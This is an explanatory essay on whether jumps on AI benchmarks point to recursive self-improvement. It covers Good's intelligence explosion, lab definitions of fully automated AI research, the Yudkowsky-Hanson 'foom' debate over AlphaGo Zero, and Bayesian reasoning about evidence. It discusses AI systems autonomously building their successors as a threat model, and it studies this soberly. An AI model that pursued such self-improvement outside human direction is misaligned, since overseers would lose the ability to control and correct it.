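# Are jumps on hard AI benchmarks evidence of an accelerating trend toward recursive self-improvement?

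## What a benchmark jump is and what it is said to show

In March 2026 the best AI models scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which people score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Some observers take a result like this as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the process may eventually run without people. Others reply that AI has been improving for years, with repeated sudden gains on particular tests, and that every earlier jump could also have been read as the start of a runaway process. The two sides disagree about how much one dramatic result should change a reasonable person's opinion, and toward what conclusion.

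A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of hundreds of small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. A capability jump is a gain on a benchmark much larger than earlier gains over a similar period. The first test in the same series, ARC-AGI-1, had one in December 2024. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2024) that models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, and that OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%. That score came in the same year that models reached 5%. It counts as a jump because the gain was much larger than earlier gains on the same test, whether or not o3 was much better than its predecessors at anything else.

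### Five claims that people run together

Someone who hears about a jump and concludes that AI is improving itself has usually passed through several claims on the way, often without noticing:

1. A model scored much higher than earlier models on one test.
2. The model's general ability rose unusually fast.
3. The rate of progress has lastingly risen.
4. AI's own work caused the rise.
5. The process will feed itself, with each gain helping to produce the next.

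Each of these can be true while the one after it is false.

A benchmark score can jump while general ability improves at its usual pace. GPT-6 Astra may be an example. Its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was enormous, but Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that the model is not far ahead of its competitors on two broader indexes, one covering coding tasks and the other many kinds of task. The score also depends on test conditions. When ARC Prize changed the harness, the software around the model that decides what it can remember and do, the same model went from 62.7% to 99.9%. These results don't rule out a real advance, and the score alone can't establish whether there was one. ARC Prize considers Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, though it declines to call the model human-level general intelligence, and an index that averages over many tasks will dilute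 a real gain in one ability.

Even if general ability did rise sharply, the rise could be a single step. A company might find a better training method and its next model might gain in a month what would normally take a year, but later models might then improve at the old pace. Something like that initial gain may have happened in early 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces a shift that many users noticed around then to one technique, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. Whether the pace stays higher after such a step depends on whether more steps follow. Acceleration means a lasting rise in the rate at which AI abilities improve, and one large gain doesn't establish it.

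Even if the rate has risen for good, AI may not be the reason, because companies also buy more chips and hire more people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The number of experiments per active experimenter at the company rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Over the same period, researchers increasingly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a model that carries out tasks of many steps with software tools). Codex may have contributed to the rise, but OpenAI adds that its supply of computing power has also grown a great deal since 2025, which lets people run more experiments whether or not an agent writes the code. The term AI-driven acceleration applies only where AI systems cause the faster progress by doing part of the research.

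The parts of AI research that AI doesn't speed up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI tools did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go five times as fast, and improving the automated part further wouldn't make it any faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early form of this limit, when the company's model Claude began to produce so much code that human review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic still expects gains to compound even if Claude never learns to pick good research problems, because each researcher would direct more and more work. But under Amdahl's law, the gains will level off unless the share of work left to people keeps shrinking.

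Getting from the first claim to the last therefore takes four steps, and the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, provided that the previous ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### What recursive self-improvement means

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than any of these tests. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good pictured ultraintelligent machines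 designing all later machines, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The argument gives a reason to think that a machine better than all human designers could improve on itself, but no reason to think that the improvements would stay large. If every generation added half as much ability as the one before, machines would go on designing better machines forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better successors, which in turn develop better ones. An intelligence explosion also requires the gains to be strong enough to keep speeding up progress.

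Salvaggio credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which was common in the industry by 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI, like many AI companies, has been pursuing recursive self-improvement. The companies use the phrase in two senses.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in the full sense, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, with no human researchers taking part. It says that the field is "not there yet" and may never get there. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities, equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI research and gives two ways to recognise it. The first is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The second is a model that brings about a generation's worth of progress,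 such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace holding for several months. OpenAI committed itself to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lower threshold covers a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

In the weaker sense, the phrase covers that assistant too. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about researchers using AI to build more capable AI. He granted that this differed from a system rewriting its own code, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI made a similar claim when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it presented as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". In practice, this meant that the team used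 early versions of the model for jobs such as debugging its training, according to Futurism.

OpenAI used both senses of the term within a few months. Its policy blueprint of June 2026 reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, and explained the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). In September the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI was already speeding up parts of the research, but that "this is not recursive self-improvement", only evidence that development was heading that way. Both statements describe the same kind of help from AI, but a reader who missed the change of definition might think that OpenAI had withdrawn a finding.

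The weaker sense is so broad that it's hard to see what it excludes. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. The newsletter Turing Post offers a more useful way to grade such statements. A modest claim is that a model contributed to AI development, for instance by writing a training script. A stronger claim is that the contribution made the next round of development more effective, and a still stronger one is that this can continue without people directing it.

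*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, defines the middle requirement more exactly. It uses the term "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to an AI system. In each round, the improver takes part of the system, along with feedback on the system's performance, and returns a changed version. The changed part may be the model or the software around it, while the improver stays the same. A system can therefore become much more capable over many rounds without getting better at producing further improvements. The process is recursive only if the improver also improves. A puzzle-game benchmark measures how well a model plays puzzle games, so a high score is only indirect evidence about the improver, and only to the extent that the same abilities help with AI research.

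### How a result supports a hypothesis

Whether a jump is evidence for any of this is a question about probability, and the basic tool for it is Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which state a probability as a ratio: a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, one part for and four parts against. It then reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true.

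Suppose you wake to a wet street. The forecast gave a 20% chance of rain overnight, so the old odds of rain are 1 to 4. The street is wet after nine in ten rainy nights, and after one in ten dry nights because a cleaning lorry sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, which is 9. Multiplying the old odds by 9 gives new odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

Now suppose the lorry washes your street on nine dry nights out of ten. Rain still makes a wet street just as likely as before, but a dry night now makes one equally likely, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of rain stays at 20%. The wet street is no evidence of rain here, even though rain would have made it wet. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first.

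The natural alternative to acceleration is steady progress, the hypothesis that abilities keep improving at the earlier rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a jump as large as Astra's has a 60% chance of occurring in a given year if AI is accelerating and a 30% chance under steady progress. The jump is then twice as likely under acceleration, so someone who gave acceleration a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that to about 33% (1 to 2), a real change of opinion but far from conviction. If steady progress produces such jumps nearly as often as acceleration does, their estimate would barely change. Most of the disagreement about jumps is over how likely they are under steady progress, which can't be determined from the result alone.

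How strongly a jump supports a hypothesis also depends on the alternative it is compared with. A jump might be twice as probable under acceleration as under steady progress, but equally probable whether new chips or AI systems doing research drive the acceleration. It would then be evidence that progress has sped up, but not that AI is the cause.

The old odds matter too. Good, a committed user of Bayes' rule, did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability. According to Gizmodo, his reason was that no evidence could have changed a disbelief of 100%, even God appearing in person. In the formula, zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Somebody who is certain that machines will never improve themselves, or that the explosion has already begun, therefore can't learn otherwise from a test score.

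Experts disagree. After o3's result in 2024, Chollet wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. When Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I see it continuing to progress", but said that progress might or might not speed up. In the same article, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

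One main view is that a jump on a test that earlier models failed is more likely if AI is accelerating than if it isn't, so it must raise the odds of acceleration, and with it of self-improvement, at least slightly. The opposing view is that steady progress routinely produces jumps, so this reasoning would turn every improvement into a sign of an intelligence explosion. A third view, between these two, is that a single result means little until one knows whether the trend has changed and what changed it.

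## The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero set off an early dispute over whether a dramatic result points to explosive progress. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just announced the program, which learned the board game Go without human examples and within three days played better than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his view of how suddenly AI could advance. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated that view with him since 2008, replied that the result was hardly evidence at all.

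### What AlphaGo Zero did

An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, trained on thousands of games between human players and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played only against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) of DeepMind reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

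AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used those estimates to look further ahead. DeepMind then adjusted the network to better predict the moves and winners of the self-played games. This made the search stronger, so the next games provided better training data. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the program played 4.9 million games in those three days. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it rediscovered joseki, the standard corner openings, and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

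### What the two had disagreed about in 2008

Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a rise in one AI's ability so fast that it leaves everything else far behind. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he held that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly, and that its ability would then rise rapidly until it neared the limits of its hardware. He thought this might take a week, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. He thought architecture, the basic design of a mind, mattered most and came mostly from deep insights. He considered stored knowledge less important because a well-designed mind could learn what it needed.

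Hanson doubted that a few insights could take anyone that far. One of his examples in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team was years ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he added a historical argument. Overall growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors had come and gone without that effect, so he thought AI redesigning itself was unlikely to have it.

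They also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky thought that humans had a better mental architecture than chimpanzees and that this mattered a lot. Hanson thought that a one-time gain had let people accumulate culture, which then accounted for most of the progress that followed.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, first noted that AlphaGo Zero used none of the joseki and tactics that people had built up over centuries and taught to children, yet it played better than the versions that did. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two and no hand-picked board features. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that the need for accumulated knowledge would hold AI back, but it had not held back this program.

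He then turned to DeepMind's lead. In Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't pull far ahead, because adapting AI to any task takes many components that companies across the economy develop and sell to one another. AlphaGo Zero needed few such components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Later work suggests that the chips weren't essential to learning Go from scratch. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that used a different method and reached roughly the original AlphaGo's level after five months of training on seven graphics chips. This result came almost a decade after AlphaGo, so it doesn't show that rivals could have kept up in 2017.

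The last part of the case was how fast computer Go had improved. In about two years, it had gone from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs far beyond any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, and that betting against the speed of its progress was a way to lose money. He wrote that reality was more extreme than his own side of the debate. Some of the people who built these programs may have been less surprised. In a March 2016 thread, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a commenter paraphrased Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, as expecting that a program could reinvent 2,500 years of human Go in "a few months or so".

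Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world, in which a program can generate all its own experience. He answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. He said that anyone whose doubts now depended on the real world being messy should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

### Speed without self-improvement

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He meant this as support for his position, since it suggested that AI could advance even more easily than he had argued. But the remark also weakens AlphaGo Zero's result as evidence for self-improvement in particular.

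Suppose that before 2017 someone thought a leap like AlphaGo Zero's had a 50% chance of happening if AI were improving itself, and a 10% chance if it weren't. Seeing such a leap without knowing its cause would multiply their odds of self-improvement by five. But this leap happened because people at DeepMind simplified the program and trained it differently. On learning this, they should raise the 10% figure, perhaps to 40%, because such leaps evidently happen without self-improvement. The next unexplained leap would then multiply the odds by only 1.25.

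AlphaGo Zero produced better games of Go for its own training, but people had designed the learning procedure, and the program never changed it. A popular article overstated this by describing the program as creating "its own AI which was as smart as itself if not smarter", according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on comparing AI with human players. The gains from training also shrank. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to above the version that played Lee Sedol, rated about 3,700, within 36 hours. After 40 days it was rated a little above 5,000, so the remaining five weeks or so had added less than half as many points as the first 36 hours.

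The result showed that an AI could pass the whole range of human skill at a hard task very quickly once someone found the right design, which is part of what Yudkowsky had argued. Hanson's reply addressed whether the same could happen across all tasks at once.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he questioned whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that rapid progress in a narrow domain was weak evidence for this, because such progress was common while progress averaged over all domains had been slow. He had estimated that, at past rates, AI with human breadth might take centuries.

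He saw AlphaGo Zero as a new example of a simple, general tool that beats people at specific jobs. Computers have long sorted lists at superhuman speed, and linear regression, a basic statistical method, makes superhuman predictions with simple arithmetic. Computer science had found many such tools without getting close to human-level general AI. He thought AlphaGo Zero's makers deserved praise, but he doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need, or close to it.

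In Hanson's experience with software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. Architecture can matter a lot within one simple tool, but it matters much less in a large system full of detail. For foom to happen, people would at some point need to have enough simple tools that a few obvious combinations could do nearly every job. The team that found the last missing tool might then overtake everyone. Hanson rejected this view but granted that neither his nor the opposing one was easy to prove wrong.

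This is why he thought the result was weak evidence. He had claimed that simple tools wouldn't be enough, not that all of them had been found, and finding another one is about equally likely whether or not his claim is true. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that really are broad. The human brain is arguably one, and broad AI systems would be others once they existed.

He had made a related argument after an earlier AlphaGo result, which Yudkowsky had also taken as confirming his own predictions. He argued that a single innovation can transform one product but barely changes a whole nation's abilities, because those are the sum of many separate activities. In his view, a Go program is like a product, while an AI that could do most of the mental work in an economy would be like a nation, and nations grow steadily.

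In December 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which reported that AlphaGo Zero's approach had also reached superhuman play at other board games within 24 hours. But each game needed its own training. *Leveling the Playing Field* recounts the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that these programs relied on human knowledge in their design and couldn't handle variations of a game without retraining. The new program's win over the chess program Stockfish was also hard to interpret because the two ran on different hardware. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post roughly estimated that the new program had 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power. Giving Stockfish that much power might have improved it by about as much as the margin of its defeat.

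### The argument among the readers

Several readers thought that Hanson had explained the result away. One called his post "very defensive" and said that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence for Yudkowsky when it was weak evidence. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. The reader agreed with Hanson that earlier game programs had captured the structure of a game through complicated combinations of parts, but said he had missed what was new, which was that DeepMind had got a better player by taking parts out.

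Another commenter argued that, since everyone agreed the result was surprising and a surprise means one's picture of the world needs changing, it "must push us in some direction". On one reading, components that had already worked on very different problems had now mastered Go, which suggests that AI methods are becoming general. On the other, people had tinkered for years to produce a system that plays only Go. The commenter couldn't see how the result favoured Hanson even on the second reading, but left open how far it favoured Yudkowsky.

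One person replying in Hanson's defence agreed that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for foom but disputed how strong it was. A big terrorist attack is evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and together these may cancel out. In the same way, the discovery of a powerful new tool can be evidence for foom even if the surrounding years, taken as a whole, aren't evidence either way. This argument holds unless powerful tools are now being found more often than before, and a debate about one tool can't settle whether they are.

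When someone in the thread asked what would change people's minds, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said it would take either a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The reader thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend but was only one data point. Someone else counted it as the third or fourth, since neural networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari game playing.

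One reader would have counted it as evidence against foom if researchers had worked hard on networks that rewrite themselves and gained little. Another, who was undecided, wanted to know how much the speed of human thinking slows research. If human thinking accounted for 90% of the time research takes, a sudden takeoff would look more likely. That figure would bear directly on whether AI could speed up its own development, unlike a Go result.

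### How the predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debates from 2008 to 2013, scored the predictions that events had since tested. It compared the two men by whose view would have left a believer less surprised. The review does not cover Yudkowsky's later forecasts against the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
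| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
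| Can good architecture replace human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |

Overall the review put Hanson slightly ahead. Readers disputed several of the verdicts, especially the one on sharing, since there is no simple way to transfer knowledge between language models. In a later comment, one reader suspected that predictions people still argue over after the fact "might have been astrology the whole time".

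The broad language models built since 2017 are the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for, and they count against his view on architecture. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was mostly one very large network of a standard type. Its design was simpler than AlphaGo's, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson acknowledged that relatively simple architectures had produced impressive performance on an impressively wide range of tasks, though he thought this was weak evidence about much more advanced AI.

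The same models support Hanson's position on knowledge and computing power. They learned from a large share of everything people have written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games. They also needed enormous amounts of computing, while Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's. More recent training on problems with checkable answers brings back some of AlphaGo Zero's learning by trial, but it starts from a model already trained on human text.

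The evidence on whether one laboratory can pull far ahead is mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Yudkowsky's post some years later, thought GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought the best systems of 2022 were not much better than the second and third best. GPT-6 Astra's rivals were similarly close on broad measures in 2026. A lead of a year or two is large in business, but far short of one system outgrowing the rest of the world.

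Hanson also noted in 2022 that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That is no longer true of the field, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but the models he was discussing had become broad without self-improvement. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that scale alone might bring systems to human level or somewhat beyond, and that AI might therefore stay at that level for a while before any foom began.

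## The argument that some results must count in favour

One reader in the AlphaGo Zero thread thought that a surprising result must change people's views in some direction. Probability theory supports the more exact claim that if some possible results would lower a person's belief, others must raise it. Suppose that every model released next year scores about the same as its predecessor on every test. Most people, including those who already doubt that AI progress is speeding up, would take this as evidence against acceleration. They must then count some other scores as evidence for it. Otherwise they would know that their belief in acceleration could only go down, and they should lower it now.

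A dramatic jump on a test that earlier models failed is the natural candidate for a result that counts in favour of acceleration. When o3 made its jump on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet said, in a comment Willison reposted, that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. If a new ability of that kind doesn't count in favour, it's hard to think of a test result that would.

The argument is a problem for anyone who treats each disappointing model as a sign that progress is levelling off but dismisses each impressive one as a quirk of the test. They could consistently say that test scores carry no information about acceleration, but then the disappointing scores wouldn't count either. Someone who wouldn't change their mind in response to any kind of result isn't treating acceleration as a question of fact. Some people do change their minds. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often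 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster who had expected progress to slow slightly in 2026 reported now expecting it to speed up.

Believers can make the same mistake in reverse. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls that in 2018 he overheard someone who was worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, "but only a priori arguments for comfort". Events could make this person more worried but never less. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a German priest who served as confessor to women condemned for witchcraft, described trials that worked this way. Judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because they believed witches feigned virtue.

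### The theorem

Let H be the hypothesis that AI progress is accelerating, and let E be a possible result, such as a jump on a benchmark in the coming year. P(H) is the probability someone gives H today. P(H|E) is the probability they should give it if the jump happens, and P(H|not E) is the probability they should give it if the year passes without one.

Either the jump happens or it doesn't, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

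P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The chance that H and E are both true is the chance of E multiplied by the chance of H given E. Applying this to both parts gives:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, each weighted by its probability, and it equals the present belief. Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, according to *Conservation of expected evidence*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky named the theorem "conservation of expected evidence" in 2007.

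Rearranging the equation shows why weak and strong results have to balance:

P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] = P(not E) × [P(H) − P(H|not E)]

The left side is the rise in belief if the jump happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens. The right side is the fall in belief if it doesn't, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. As long as the jump is neither certain nor impossible, the rise is positive exactly when the fall is. So anyone whose belief in acceleration would fall after a year without a jump must also raise it after a year with one.

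A sceptic can accept that a particular jump counts in favour of acceleration and still think acceleration unlikely. Yudkowsky's *Update Yourself Incrementally* uses the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Someone who correctly believes this will still see tails about once in twenty throws, and each tail is evidence against their belief. They don't need to explain it away, because the heads will outweigh it. Even Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero's result only "an element of evidence" for his side.

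### A worked example

Suppose someone gives acceleration a 20% chance. They think a jump has a 50% chance of happening this year if AI is accelerating and a 20% chance if it isn't.

Out of 100 equally likely futures, AI is accelerating in 20, and half of those (10) contain a jump. AI is not accelerating in the other 80, and a fifth of those (16) contain a jump. AI is accelerating in 10 of the 26 futures with a jump, so after seeing one, this person should give acceleration a probability of 10/26, or about 38.5%. AI is also accelerating in 10 of the 74 futures without a jump, so after a year without one, the probability should be 10/74, or about 13.5%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two probabilities average 0.26 × 38.5% + 0.74 × 13.5%, which is 20%, the same as the starting probability.

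The rise is nearly three times as large as the fall because a quarter without a jump is nearly three times as likely as a quarter with one. The imbalance grows as the result gets rarer. Suppose that an enormous jump has a 10% chance in any quarter if AI is accelerating and a 1% chance otherwise. Seeing one would raise this person's probability of acceleration from 20% to 71%, while a quarter without one would lower it only to about 18.5%.

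Falls of a point and a half are easy to ignore, but they add up. If the quarters are independent of one another given whether AI is accelerating, ten in a row without an enormous jump would take the person from 20% to about 9%. If the jump then arrived, they should end up at 49%, well short of 71%. People can easily get this wrong because quiet quarters, unlike jumps, don't make the news. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that an observation is balanced by the failure to make it, which is not the same as observing its opposite. So a jump is balanced by a period in which nobody reports one, even if no score falls. Someone who raises their estimate after every jump and never lowers it in between will drift towards certainty whether or not AI is accelerating.

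People can also read too much into the quiet periods. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about Western weapons for Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk that Russia will use a nuclear weapon, and under the second, there is no risk. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new types of weapon arrive without a nuclear strike should lower their probability for the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. For the same reason, three ordinary model releases are only weak evidence against a hypothesis under which most releases would be ordinary.

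Even if a jump is equally likely whatever drives the acceleration, it can still make self-improvement more probable. Suppose the original 20% is split evenly between acceleration driven by AI itself and acceleration driven by more chips and staff. After a jump, each rises from 10% to about 19%, because steady progress has become less likely. Without evidence about the cause, the argument can't raise the probability of self-improvement any further.

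### Which way a belief can be expected to move

The theorem requires only that the average of a person's possible later estimates equal their current one, so a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise. The person in the worked example knows they have a 74% chance of ending the year with a lower estimate than they started with. People often shorten the theorem to a rule that nobody should expect their belief to move in a known direction, which is wrong if taken literally.

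Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise to 100%. They can't move to 100% in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero, and that fall would be 99 times as large as the rise.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains that rational forecasts of whether something will happen before a deadline often move steadily in one direction. If a war could break out on any day, each peaceful day should lower the forecast a little, while an outbreak would send it straight to 100%. Such a forecast often declines steadily for a long time. Going straight to zero would have been overconfident, even though the gradual decline makes the forecaster look too slow. Yudkowsky had written on Facebook that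 a sane person's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk", with no direction that others could foresee. Lewis replies that steady movement is a very unreliable sign of irrationality. A better check is whether, over many questions, the events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

Lewis also argues that people should usually expect new evidence to support whatever they already think more likely. Someone who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president might go to 63% after favourable news and to 54% after unfavourable news. For these to average 60%, the favourable news must be twice as likely as the unfavourable. By the same reasoning, someone who gives acceleration a 20% chance should usually expect the coming year to make them more doubtful, while someone who gives it an 80% chance should usually expect to become more confident. Both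 can be reasoning correctly when they expect events to support their view.

There are exceptions, and one matters for an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with this example. A passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their overall risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There will probably be no sign, and the passenger's estimated risk of death will then rise to 10%. They therefore expect to become more worried, even though they expect to survive.

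Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen may be in the same position. They may think that AI will probably come to do much of the work of AI research, but that a runaway process probably won't follow. As AI takes over more of the research, their estimate of the chance of an explosion should rise, but only by about as much as they expected. If the passenger finds no sign and suddenly puts the risk of death at 50%, either they have noticed something else about the river or the original 8% was wrong.

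Carlsmith gives a general limit on such changes. Nobody should think there is more than a one-in-x chance that their probability for a claim will grow x-fold. That means at most a 50% chance that it will double and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The limit holds because the average of their possible future probabilities should equal their current one. If someone at 20% thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 40%, those cases alone would contribute 24 points to an average that should be 20.

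By the same reasoning, the more strongly someone expected a jump, the less it can raise their probability of acceleration. That probability after a jump can't be more than the probability before it divided by the probability of the jump. Someone who thought acceleration 20% likely and a jump 80% likely can go no higher than 25% after the jump, however impressive the model looks. If they had thought the jump 26% likely, the limit would be about 77%.

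Carlsmith applied the limit to his own record. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. Under the limit, he should have thought a rise that large less than 50% likely. He allows that he may have received worrying evidence in between, but he also thinks the first figure may have been too low. He had given a 65% chance to the relevant AI systems arriving by 2070, so a 5% risk implied about 92% confidence that people would be safe even once those systems existed. On reflection, he didn't expect to feel that safe. He advises anyone who finds such a mistake to admit it and adopt the better figure, even if it is inconsistent with the old one.

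### The reflection principle

Philosophers were debating a related rule well before 2007. The reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in a paper called "Belief and the Will", concerns what people should think today about their own future opinions. On the supposition that you will later give a claim a probability of r, you should give it a probability of r now:

P(H | my later probability for H is r) = r

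Averaging over all possible values of r again makes today's belief equal the average of the possible later ones. But conservation of expected evidence follows from the rules of probability for someone who learns whether E is true and changes their belief accordingly, whereas Reflection applies to whatever the person will actually come to believe, for good reasons or bad.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a diachronic Dutch book argument, as *Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets are made at different times. We can construct one from Carlsmith's essay. Suppose that in 2023 someone expects that, if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly clever, they will put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They agree that in that case they will sell,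 for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. When the model arrives, it is frighteningly clever, and their estimate jumps to 50%. They must now sell for $30 a ticket that they think is worth $50. A bookmaker could buy it and sell it back to them for $45, leaving them $15 poorer whether or not the catastrophe happens.

Critics answered with cases in which it would be foolish to defer to a later opinion. Van Fraassen (1995) takes Ulysses as the model for most of these. Ulysses foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement, so he had no reason to adopt in advance whatever he would believe while listening. Carlsmith's everyday example is people with a fear of flying, who know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, which is no reason to think so today. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a narrower rule for people who fully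 trust how their later self will respond to evidence. They should believe what they expect that later self would believe if it had forgotten none of the evidence they have now.

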